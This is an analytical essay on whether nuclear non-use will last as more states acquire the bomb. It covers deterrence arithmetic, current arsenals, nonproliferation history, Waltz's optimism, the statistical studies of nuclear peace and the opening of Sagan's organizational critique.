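# Whether nuclear self-restraint holds as the number of nuclear-armed states grows

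## What is nuclear self-restraint, and how many states must exercise it?

Nuclear self-restraint is a nuclear-armed state's choice not to use its nuclear weapons. The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since. In those 81 years, the number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one to nine. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using their nuclear weapons. Scholars disagree about whether this restraint will last if more states acquire them. Proliferation optimists expect the spread of nuclear weapons to make war less likely, because each nuclear-armed state gives its enemies a reason to be careful, while pessimists expect it to make nuclear use more likely, whether ordered or accidental.

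Choosing not to use nuclear weapons differs from choosing not to build them. Japan has the reactors, plutonium and engineers to make a bomb but has never made one. The United States had roughly 300 bombs in late 1950, when Chinese troops drove its army back through Korea, and President Truman did not use them. Only cases like Truman's show how a state behaves once it has the weapons, but decisions like Japan's determine how many states ever have to decide whether to use them. An accidental explosion, or a launch by an officer without orders, is strictly speaking not a breach of self-restraint, because nobody in charge chose it. That distinction would make no difference to the victims, and a good part of the pessimists' case concerns such events.

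### Deterrence between two states

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would harm the actor more than the act would benefit it. Suppose state A wants to seize a province from a hostile state, B, and the province is worth G to A. If B retaliates with nuclear weapons, A loses L, and A puts the probability of retaliation at p. A calculating government in A holds back whenever p × L is greater than G. If the province is worth 10 and A would lose its main cities, worth 1,000, then any chance of retaliation above 1 percent should be enough to deter it. This is why optimists think that a small arsenal deters even when retaliation is uncertain.

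The weak point is p, because A may try to destroy B's weapons before B can fire them. Strategists call this counterforce: targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and command posts rather than its cities. Say A's attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of B's missiles. If B has ten, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, about 35 percent. If B has fifty, five survive on average and the chance that none does is about half a percent. B now has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive an attack and hit back. (The arithmetic flatters B a little. It treats each missile's fate as independent, and one hit on B's command post might silence all fifty.)

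When A and B both have such forces, they are mutually vulnerable, meaning each can devastate the other even after being struck first. Neither then gains anything from first use, or using a nuclear weapon before the opponent does, that would outweigh the retaliation.

The case is less clear when B has only ten missiles. A still faces a 65 percent chance that at least one gets through, and an optimist will say that no province is worth that risk. But in a crisis, A may no longer be choosing between taking a province and staying at peace. If A believes that B is about to fire, it is choosing between being hit by one missile and being hit by ten. B can make the same calculation and knows that it might lose everything within the hour, so it also has a reason to fire early. The theory therefore gives strong grounds for expecting restraint between rivals with secure forces, but much weaker grounds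 for expecting it from a newcomer with a few missiles in known places. It also assumes that the ruler places a high value on the country's cities and that officers fire only when ordered to.

### The nine

Nine states held an estimated 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The table gives the states' military stockpiles, which exclude about 2,400 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

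| State | First test | Stockpile, January 2026 | Of which deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| Russia | 1949 | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 120 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 280 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 34 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 0 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 0 |
| Israel | none acknowledged; presumed to have had weapons from about 1967 | 90 | 0 |

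All of these are estimates, and the smaller ones are especially uncertain. Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons. The evidence for Indian and Chinese deployments is partial, and Kristensen and Korda consider both estimates quite uncertain. India's date is also open to interpretation, because its government called the 1974 explosion peaceful and usable weapons came years later.

The United States and Russia hold about 83 percent of the usable warheads, and nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. Most of the nine nuclear-armed states keep the option of using nuclear weapons first. China has pledged never to do so, and Kristensen and Korda note that its government repeated the pledge in November 2025, even as it builds the silos and early-warning satellites that would let it fire before incoming missiles land. India has made a similar pledge, with an exception for responding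 to chemical or biological attacks.

Four other states once had nuclear weapons on their soil and gave them up. South Africa built six bombs in secret and dismantled them around 1990, shortly before the end of apartheid. It is the only state that has built its own arsenal and then scrapped it. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996. Moscow had kept the launch codes for those weapons.

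### Why the club stayed small

In October 1960, presidential candidate John F. Kennedy warned in a televised debate that ten, fifteen or twenty nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. At the end of 1964 there were five. In March 1963, as president, he warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975. Since then, only Pakistan and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons and kept them.

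Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and his figures were conditional on diplomacy failing. Such estimates also tended to count the states that could build a bomb, which far outnumbered those that wanted one. Still, several governments that did want a bomb, or were seriously considering one, ended up without one, and the usual account gives three reasons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested before 1967. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, these members may develop civil nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate toward disarmament. The treaty makes abstaining less risky, because a state that forgoes the bomb can see that its neighbors have too.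 Nearly every country belongs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

It is hard to tell how much the treaty did by itself, since states that didn't want a bomb had the least reason to refuse to sign. The treaty did not stop Iraq, a member, from running a secret weapons program in the 1980s. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington advocacy group, says the discoveries in Iraq and North Korea in the early 1990s exposed the limits of the standard inspections. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a stricter arrangement that lets inspectors visit sites where a state has declared no nuclear material.

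American promises to defend allies probably mattered as much as the treaty did. Many of the countries best able to build a bomb in 1963, including West Germany, Italy, Canada, Australia and Japan, were allies that the United States had promised to defend, with nuclear weapons if necessary. An ally that trusted this promise had little need for its own arsenal. Washington could also threaten to withdraw its protection. In the mid-1970s, American officials told South Korea that a weapons program would put the whole alliance at risk, and Seoul gave up the French plant that would have supplied its plutonium. Similar pressure finally led Taiwan to shut down its program in 1988.

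The United States, often alongside Israel, used harsher methods against states outside its alliances. Israeli aircraft bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Libya surrendered its program in 2003 after years of sanctions. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and reporters have traced it to the American and Israeli governments. Both countries have since bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Force can backfire, and historians still dispute whether the 1981 raid slowed Iraq's program or drove Saddam Hussein to build a larger, better hidden one.

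All this affects how far the record since 1945 can be trusted as a guide. Counting from the first test (or 1967 for Israel), the nine nuclear states have about 520 years of possession among them, and the five that the NPT recognizes account for some 360 of those. Nonproliferation efforts did not exclude states at random. They stopped Saddam Hussein, Muammar Gaddafi and Bashar al-Assad, whom few people would have trusted to be cautious with nuclear weapons. But they also kept out West Germany, Sweden and Japan, which would presumably have been careful owners, so the bias runs in both directions. Restraint has been tested only in a small group that others were kept from joining, so the record provides little evidence about a world of twenty or thirty nuclear states in which nobody prevents others from joining.

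### What pushes the number upward now

The American promise is weaker than it was. Kristensen and Korda describe European governments seeking to supplement it, partly because of the second Trump administration's hostile language about NATO. In March 2025 Friedrich Merz, about to become Germany's chancellor, said he wanted to discuss nuclear sharing with France and Britain. That July the French and British governments agreed in the Northwood Declaration that they could coordinate their nuclear forces. In January 2026 the prime minister of Sweden, which had its own nuclear weapons program until the 1960s, said his government had begun talking to France and Britain about possible cooperation. President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026. If these arrangements satisfy Germany and Sweden, the number of nuclear states in Europe will stay the same even as the number of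 warheads grows.

US allies in East Asia have no regional partner with nuclear weapons, as European allies have in France and Britain, so doubts about American protection there could lead more directly to a tenth nuclear-armed state. In January 2023, South Korea's then president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said his country might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. A year earlier, a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey had found that 71 percent of South Koreans favored building them. South Korea has remained in the NPT.

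Recent wars have also made nuclear self-restraint look riskier. Ukraine gave up its inherited warheads in exchange for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it anyway. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, warned in the institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

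Saudi Arabia is the country to watch in the Middle East. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that the kingdom would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. In July 2026 the American and Saudi energy ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. The Arms Control Association reads the text as opening a path to enriching uranium in the kingdom up to 20 percent. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent and bombs about 90, but the early stages take most of the effort, so a state with 20 percent material has done roughly nine tenths of the work of reaching bomb grade. The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol, which allows broader inspections. A narrower set of inspections will cover only the sites where the two countries cooperate.

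Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, reports that enrichment in Saudi Arabia must wait for a two-year study of whether it makes commercial sense. President Trump has also said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognizing Israel, a condition that is not in the text. Saudi Arabia cannot yet produce material for a bomb, and nobody has shown that it has broken its NPT obligations. Even so, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), a December 3 analysis by a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, dates the agreement's entry into force to later that month. Saudi Arabia may also be able to get nuclear protection from Pakistan. The two countries signed a defense pact in September 2025, and Pakistan's defense minister has suggested that its nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, but he has also denied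 that nuclear weapons were part of the plan.

The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has lapsed. New START, signed in 2010, held each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (those on long-range missiles and bombers) and 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Breaking Defense, 2026). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the caps, and President Putin later offered to observe them informally for a year after the treaty ended. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington had given no formal answer when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Six days later, Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

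New START's expiry affects the number of warheads more than the number of states that have them. It could still affect the number of states through the NPT, whose other members can fairly complain that the nuclear powers no longer keep their commitment to pursue disarmament. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to close without an agreed final document, and SIPRI's director expects the loss of New START to damage the NPT's legitimacy further. He may be right, but the treaty kept gaining members through the 1970s and early 1980s while the superpowers were adding warheads, which suggests that most states decide about the bomb by looking at their neighbors and allies.

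The leaders of the three largest nuclear powers, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump, met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), adds one sentence on the subject, a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The slogan dates from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's meeting in 1985. All five NPT nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

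The three leaders set no date for the dialogue, no limit on warheads and no rule against first use. They also announced no arms control talks. China has long refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the conflicts missing from the text, including Ukraine, Iran, Gaza, Sudan and Taiwan. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the sentence on nuclear war and asked for action to follow it, while Putin conceded that nobody would be forced to comply. The signatories control almost nine tenths of the world's usable warheads, so a working dialogue among them would matter. It would still leave out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, none of which now accepts even the loose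 obligations that the NPT puts on the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes.

### Four explanations of non-use

There is still no agreement on why none of the nine nuclear states has used a weapon since 1945, and four explanations recur. Leaders may have feared retaliation, in which case new nuclear states should also hold back, provided that they and their rivals can retaliate. The stakes may never have been high enough, since no nuclear state has yet faced conquest or the certain fall of its government while it still had its weapons. A norm may have developed that makes nuclear use look shameful or reckless, and new nuclear states may or may not come to share it. Or there may have been so few nuclear states, watched so closely, that no leader inclined to use the weapons has yet faced a crisis that could lead to their use.

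## Why might more nuclear-armed states mean fewer wars, and do the statistics agree?

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, made the best-known case for tolerating more nuclear-armed states in a short essay, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (Waltz, 1981). He expected the six or seven nuclear states of the day to eventually grow to ten, twelve or eighteen, and thought wars would become rarer as a result. He found it odd that most writers expected new nuclear states to use the weapons against one another, when no state had used one in war since a second state acquired them.

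### Waltz's premises

Waltz began by arguing that the costs of nuclear war are easy to foresee. Before 1945, governments often went to war because they misjudged their chances and expected even defeat to be bearable. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory. In 1914 Germany and France each hoped to win, although both thought their forces evenly matched. To predict how such a war would end, a government had to guess at allies, generalship and luck. A government thinking of attacking a nuclear-armed state only has to estimate how many of its own cities it might lose, and it would decide against attacking whether the number was two or ten.

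Waltz also thought that very few warheads would be enough to deter an attack. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, had set the standard at killing a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroying at least half of Soviet industry. Waltz called such estimates absurdly high. He doubted that Libya would attack Israel's arsenal if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. He also had a real example in China, whose missiles in 1981 were few and inaccurate. One analyst believed that the Soviet Union had located virtually all of them. Waltz replied that this was not good enough, because the rest might destroy Vladivostok, Novosibirsk and Tomsk, and perhaps Moscow too.

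The attacker could escape this danger only by destroying every warhead, and Waltz doubted that any government could be sure of doing that. Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide and light enough to move. A poor country might deploy ten real ones and ten dummies and let its enemies suspect that it had more. Before striking, an attacker would have to know how many weapons there were, where they were, and that none would be moved or fired before the strike hit. Waltz noted that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American air commanders promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles on the island but would not guarantee all of them, and President Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

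Waltz argued that the mere possibility of retaliation was frightening enough to deter an attacker. An old objection is that a government that has lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, so it might not strike back. Waltz answered that no attacker could count on this. He added that a state values its own territory more than an invader does, which makes the defender's threat more believable. He accepted that, by the same reasoning, a state can't credibly threaten nuclear war over land it does not clearly own, so he thought Arab attacks on territory occupied by Israel would remain possible even if Israel announced that it had the bomb.

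Critics of proliferation often pointed to rulers such as Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom they considered irrational. Waltz's argument assumed only that rulers, rational or not, wanted to avoid losing everything. Amin stopped goading Britain once it looked as though British troops might come. Gaddafi accepted mediation after Egyptian aircraft bombed a Libyan base in 1977. Waltz thought nuclear weapons would have deterred even Hitler in the late 1930s, when his gambles were still fairly calculated, and that Hitler's generals might have refused a suicidal order.

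Hitler in 1945, with nothing left to lose, is a much harder case. Waltz answered that a defeated ruler's authority tends to vanish (Hitler apparently ordered the use of gas that year and nobody obeyed), and that no state would push a nuclear-armed enemy to decisive defeat. The second answer relies heavily on the enemy, who has to guess when the ruler would become desperate. Waltz also said that a nuclear strike on a rival could not save a regime collapsing from within. That is true, but a ruler who wanted revenge might launch one anyway.

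Waltz's last premise was that nuclear weapons were spreading slowly, with the number of nuclear states reaching only seven in 35 years. He thought this slow growth gave governments time to learn what the weapons could and couldn't do, a claim the political scientist Michael Horowitz later tested by comparing new nuclear states with experienced ones. Waltz opposed rapid proliferation, but he also thought the United States was wrong to work so hard to keep every newcomer out.

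Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, points out that optimists and pessimists largely agree on what would make the spread of nuclear weapons safe. A new nuclear state must not be attacked while it is still building its arsenal, the arsenal must be able to survive a first strike, and no weapon may go off by accident or without orders. Optimists think that fear of devastation gives every government a reason to meet these conditions and that meeting them is easy. Pessimists accept that governments have this reason but doubt that they will meet them.

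### The case for an Iranian bomb

Three decades later, Waltz applied the argument to Iran in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012). He saw three ways the crisis over its nuclear program could end. Sanctions and diplomacy might persuade Iran to give up seeking a weapon, which he thought unlikely. Iran might stop just short of building one, which might satisfy Washington but would leave Israel with a reason to continue its sabotage and assassinations. Or Iran might test a bomb, the outcome he preferred. He blamed the region's instability on Israel's nuclear monopoly, which gave its enemies a motive to catch up and Israel a motive to bomb them before they did.

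Waltz argued that a bomb would make Iran more careful, as it had made Mao's China, India and Pakistan. He rejected the view that the Iranian government was suicidal, since it had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz and then decided against it. Nor did he expect it to give a bomb to terrorists, because the United States could probably trace the material and no government would hand such an expensive weapon to people it couldn't control. He also doubted that an Iranian bomb would start an arms race, since Israel's had not.

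Some of these examples are weaker than Waltz made them look. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil, in Kashmir, a year after their 1998 nuclear tests. Iraq, Libya and Syria started nuclear programs after Israel had the bomb. *Iran and the Bomb* (Kahl and Waltz, 2012) contains a reply to Waltz by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, and Waltz's answer. Kahl expected a nuclear Iran to bring more terrorism and a risk of nuclear war. Waltz was willing to accept more low-level conflict in exchange for the stability he expected from deterrence.

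Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear sites but not those of North Korea, which has the bomb. Optimists can fairly cite this as evidence that nuclear weapons protect the state that owns them, though Waltz made the larger claim that these weapons would also make the whole region safer.

### How small a risk deters?

Waltz wrote that a low probability of a highly destructive reply is enough to deter. His argument can be put into algebra, though he didn't do so himself. Suppose a state is considering a surprise attack on a rival's arsenal. It gains G if it destroys every warhead and loses L if even one survives and hits a city, which has probability s. The attack is worth (1 − s) × G − s × L on average, which is negative whenever s is greater than G/(G + L).

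Under this condition, a slightly lower probability of retaliation deters the attacker than under p × L > G, the test for seizing a province, because there the attacker kept the province even if the victim retaliated. When the loss is a hundred times the gain, the thresholds barely differ, at 0.99 percent here and 1 percent for the province.

The table sets the loss at 1,000 and varies the prize. The last column assumes that the rival has ten missiles, that each survives or is destroyed independently of the others, and that any surviving missile reaches its target.

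| Prize (G) | The attack does not pay if the chance of a surviving warhead exceeds | Success rate the attacker needs against each missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 99.05% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 93.3% |

A 90 percent success rate, like the one the air commanders offered Kennedy, is too low even in the bottom row, where the prize is worth as much as everything the attacker might lose.

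The result also holds under pessimistic assumptions about the defender. Suppose the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of the ten missiles, half of the survivors fail to launch, and missile defenses stop half of those that do. The chance that at least one gets through is still 22 percent. If the defending government would carry out its threat only one time in ten, the chance falls to about 2 percent, which is still twice the chance needed to protect a prize worth 10.

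Most of the serious objections to Waltz challenge an assumption behind this calculation. One assumption is that the state reasons as a single mind and controls its own weapons. The political scientist Scott Sagan, Waltz's main opponent, argued that military organizations often act against the interests of the states they serve. Another assumption is that the person deciding would count the destruction of a city as a loss, which may not be true of a dictator in a bunker. The calculation also concerns attacks large enough to provoke a nuclear reply, and has little bearing on smaller ones. This gap leads to the stability–instability paradox, the idea that when all-out nuclear war looks too destructive to both sides, smaller conflicts between them become safer to start.

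The American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press dispute the assumption that a state that does not strike will be left in peace. Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of their book *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) and three others, describes their view that a small arsenal deters in peacetime but becomes a prime target once fighting starts. They argue that the Soviet arsenal of the 1950s made an American attack less likely but would have made it far worse if war had come anyway.

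The same calculation covers this case if the prize stays at 10, the loss from one or two surviving missiles stays at 1,000, and the loss from all ten is 5,000. At a 90 percent success rate, striking still leaves a 65 percent chance of a survivor, so the attacker's average loss is about 650. The average loss from waiting is 5,000 times the probability that the enemy fires first. Striking therefore becomes the less bad choice once the attacker puts that probability above 13 percent. If the attacker regards losing one city as nearly as terrible as losing ten, which is how Waltz expected rulers to think, it should wait unless the probability exceeds about 65 percent. Much of the disagreement about small arsenals in a crisis is about which of these attitudes leaders would have.

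### The dispute over the "nuclear revolution"

In the 1980s Waltz, Robert Jervis and other scholars drew wider conclusions from deterrence that became known as the theory of the nuclear revolution. If two rivals are mutually vulnerable, neither can win a war against the other. More warheads, allies or strategic territory would then add nothing to their safety, so they could stop competing for them. Crises should also become rare, because the state defending the status quo usually cares more about the outcome, so a challenger can expect to fail.

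The superpowers did not behave like this. The Soviet stockpile kept growing long after both sides could destroy each other, reaching about 40,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Green, in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), accepts that the theory came to dominate the study of nuclear politics but argues that the two governments never believed it. His evidence, as Avey describes it, comes from declassified records of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations. All three used arms control talks to restrain the Soviet advantage in numbers while protecting the American advantage in quality. Green thinks they had sound reasons, since a military edge could divert an enemy's resources, reassure allies and perhaps one day offer a way to win.

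Lieber and Press go further and question whether mutual vulnerability lasts. A review published by the US Air Force's Air University divides their case into three claims: nuclear stalemate is hard to achieve, it can erode afterward, and it may not prevent conventional attacks. The erosion comes from more accurate weapons, better sensors and faster data processing, including artificial intelligence, which make hidden missiles easier to find and so can lower s in the calculation. If they are right, a new nuclear state can't rely on ten missiles indefinitely, as Waltz supposed. It has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals' ability to find them, and it is least able to do so in its early years.

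Avey found that these critics, in all four books, still accept that nuclear weapons make major war between their owners less likely. This puzzles him because their own arguments seem to undermine it. If the theory is wrong about arms races, allies and crises, there is less reason to trust it about war. Nuclear weapons have also caused some of the confrontations they supposedly prevent. One of the critics, the historian Francis Gavin, traces the most dangerous crises of the Cold War to the existence of the weapons.

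Optimists reply that an arms race, however wasteful, is not a war, and Waltz had already allowed that human folly might lead governments to buy more weapons than they needed. Green's documents count against folly as an explanation, because they show that officials knew what they wanted from the competition. Another reply, from d'Ambruoso (2021) in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, is that officials who never get to test their weapons in battle can only imagine their wars, so beliefs and symbols matter more, and a numerical lead can seem important even if it would decide nothing.

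Avey himself offers what seems to be the best defense, which is that leaders may believe they hold an advantage and still fear losing control of a war through a false alarm, a panicked commander or a conventional raid that happens to hit nuclear missiles. An arms race that makes arsenals more delicate adds to this fear, giving them another reason not to fight. But this defense makes peace depend partly on the chance of losing control, which Waltz had argued was small. The two positions are compatible if leaders fear such accidents more than the odds justify. Even then, the risk has to stay high enough to frighten leaders but low enough that they never actually lose control, and no one has explained what would keep it in that range.

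Nuclear weapons may have had little to do with the long peace. Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' general satisfaction with their positions would have kept them from fighting anyway. Testing this means comparing states that have nuclear weapons with similar states that don't.

### What the statistical studies found

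Most researchers who test this statistically treat each pair of states in each year as one observation. France and Brazil in 1975 are one "pair-year," and India and Pakistan in 1999 are another. They record whether the two states fought a war, usually defined as a conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths, or had a militarized dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against the other. They then estimate how the odds of conflict differ when neither, one or both states have nuclear weapons, allowing for other influences.

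*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) applied this method to all pairs of states and found some support for both sides of the debate. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war were much lower, but the states took more risks in lesser disputes. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely than between two states without nuclear weapons.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalyzed the question and noted that the earlier estimate implied two nuclear-armed states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. The size of that figure seems to come mostly from the way it was computed. If a group contains no wars, a standard regression model can always fit the data a little better by making the estimated effect larger, so the estimate grows until the software stops at some enormous number.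 With what they considered more suitable methods, Bell and Miller found that nuclear-armed pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war, and neither more nor less prone to small clashes.

"Not significantly less likely" means only that any difference in the data could be due to chance. Nuclear weapons may still have an effect, and with so few wars to study, even a large one could go undetected.

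Bell and Miller also found more low-level conflict, though not more war, in pairs where only one state had nuclear weapons. They thought that a state's interests expand once it has the bomb, which draws it into more disputes. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, challenged the related finding that nuclear-armed states start more disputes. He showed that it depended on including every possible pair of countries and pooling them as if they were all alike. When he allowed for differences between pairs, the emboldening effect became unreliable, but a deterrent effect held up. Other states were less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in a dispute. Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, a plainer account of the same research, suggests that a threat to use nuclear weapons to defend one's own territory is easier to believe than a threat to use them to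 seize someone else's.

Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that the opponents of nuclear-armed states were more hesitant to turn to violence, but that having nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

Such hesitation does not always prevent war. Avey's *Tempting Fate* (2019), a book about non-nuclear states that confront nuclear-armed ones, cites a widely used list that includes 16 wars between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state from 1945 to 2010, against 19 between states with no nuclear weapons. China fought the United States in Korea, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, and Vietnam fought China in 1979. Avey explains that the weaker side gambles that its actions will not give the nuclear state enough reason to accept the military and diplomatic drawbacks of using the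 bomb. Egypt's attack fits this explanation well, because Egypt fought to regain the Sinai, which Israel had captured six years earlier, and did not threaten Israel's survival. The attack also fits Waltz's view that deterrence does not cover disputed land.

These wars show that being able to destroy an enemy with nuclear weapons is not enough to deter it if it expects the weapons to stay unused. This matters when only one of two rivals acquires the bomb, which is how most nuclear rivalries begin. The wars don't refute Waltz's main claim, which was about rivals that both have nuclear weapons.

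### Too few pairs and too few wars

Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, show how little evidence there is on pairs of nuclear-armed states. Their data cover 1954 to 2010, and their conflict score, which combines the hostility and severity of disputes, reaches 7 in the worst cases.

| Pairs of states | Number of pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither nuclear-armed | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
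| One nuclear-armed | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both nuclear-armed | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

Pairs with two nuclear-armed states account for about one pair-year in 500. They also have by far the highest average conflict score, more likely because states build nuclear weapons when they have dangerous enemies than because the weapons cause conflict. Of these 44 pairs, 25 had no conflict at all. Some were allies, such as Britain and France, and others, such as China and Israel, had no history of fighting. The five pairs with the most conflict were India–Pakistan, US–China, US–Russia, US–Pakistan and Russia–China. They produced roughly 85 percent of the group's total, calculated by multiplying each pair's score by its years, so a statistical claim about "nuclear pairs" is largely about these five.

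The result can depend on which pairs of states are used for comparison. Combining Avey's list with these pair-years gives a rough rate of 19 wars in 514,000 pair-years for states without nuclear weapons. (The periods differ by a few years, and one war can involve several pairs.) At that rate, we would expect about 0.04 of a war in the 1,115 pair-years in which both states had nuclear weapons. We could therefore learn nothing about the effect of nuclear weapons from finding no wars, and the single war on record, Kargil, would look like an excess. But the average includes pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which were never likely to fight.

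The five quarrelsome pairs alone account for 193 pair-years. If such rivals would fight once every fifty years without nuclear weapons, about four wars should have occurred. Chance alone would produce one or none about 10 percent of the time, so a single war is fairly good evidence that something held them back. If they would have fought only once a century, chance would produce one or none 42 percent of the time, and the record would be very weak evidence. The answer therefore depends on how often rivals such as the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought without nuclear weapons, which nobody can observe.

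The result also depends too heavily on a single case. Kargil counts as a war because more than 1,000 people died in it. If the toll had been somewhat lower, the data would contain no wars between nuclear-armed states, and the estimated effect would again be infinite.

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to find better comparisons using synthetic control. For each nuclear pair, they built a weighted blend of other pairs whose conflicts had followed a similar course before the weapons arrived, then compared how the two fared afterward. This avoids comparing India and Pakistan with a pair as different as Botswana and Costa Rica. They had enough data for three nuclear pairs: India–Pakistan, China–India and US–North Korea. Only one showed the rise in conventional conflict that the stability–instability paradox predicts. Three cases are still very few, and a blend of other pairs cannot account for everything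 else that changed between two rivals in the same years.

Some effects of nuclear weapons never appear in the data. Good Authority's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* reports Gavin's objection that nuclear weapons may have much of their effect before a crisis begins. If a government is too frightened to make a demand, there is no dispute to count. The usual lists may also omit some kinds of conflict. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, attributes the mixed results of earlier studies to their neglect of indirect conflicts. If nuclear-armed rivals move their fighting into other countries' wars, a drop in direct clashes overstates how peaceful they have become.

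All of these studies measure how often states fight, but Waltz's argument also depends on how deadly the wars are. Suppose nuclear weapons cut the chance of war between two rivals by nine tenths but made any war that did occur fifty times as deadly. Expected deaths would rise fivefold, even though deterrence would look very successful in the statistics. Knopf makes a similar point about policy: a theory can predict better than its rivals and still be a dangerous guide if the few cases it gets wrong are nuclear wars. Waltz had considered this, and thought that a nuclear war between small states would be a catastrophe for them but would not draw in the superpowers, and "the world will not end." His case for more nuclear states therefore depends on the damage staying local as well as on wars being rare, and the record of disputes since 1945 can't test whether the damage would stay local.

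## Why might military organizations defeat the logic of deterrence?

Scott Sagan's alternative to Waltz's theory centers on the people who store, guard, move and would fire nuclear weapons. They work for air forces, navies and missile commands, which have habits and ambitions of their own, whereas Waltz pictures a government weighing a prize against the cities it might lose. Sagan's *More Will Be Worse* began as a 1994 article and became his half of a book-length debate with Waltz. He thinks sensible rulers will want well-protected, carefully guarded weapons and may not get them, so his case doesn't depend on new nuclear states having mad rulers.

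### How large organizations behave

Sagan takes his premises from organization theory, the study of how firms, agencies and armies reach decisions. Large organizations cannot examine every option, so they rely on shortcuts, a limitation theorists call bounded rationality. Their staff follow standard procedures instead of thinking each case through, settle for the first option that seems good enough, and look for information where they have looked before. They also tend to focus on what they can measure. A bomber command might take pride in how many aircraft it can launch on time and give little thought to whether they would survive a surprise attack.

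Departments within an organization also compete. Sagan quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who observed that sales and production conflict in every firm, as do doctors and administrators in hospitals. Similarly, a missile crew, its headquarters and the general staff can want different things, and a practice that is bad for the country may persist because it suits one of them.

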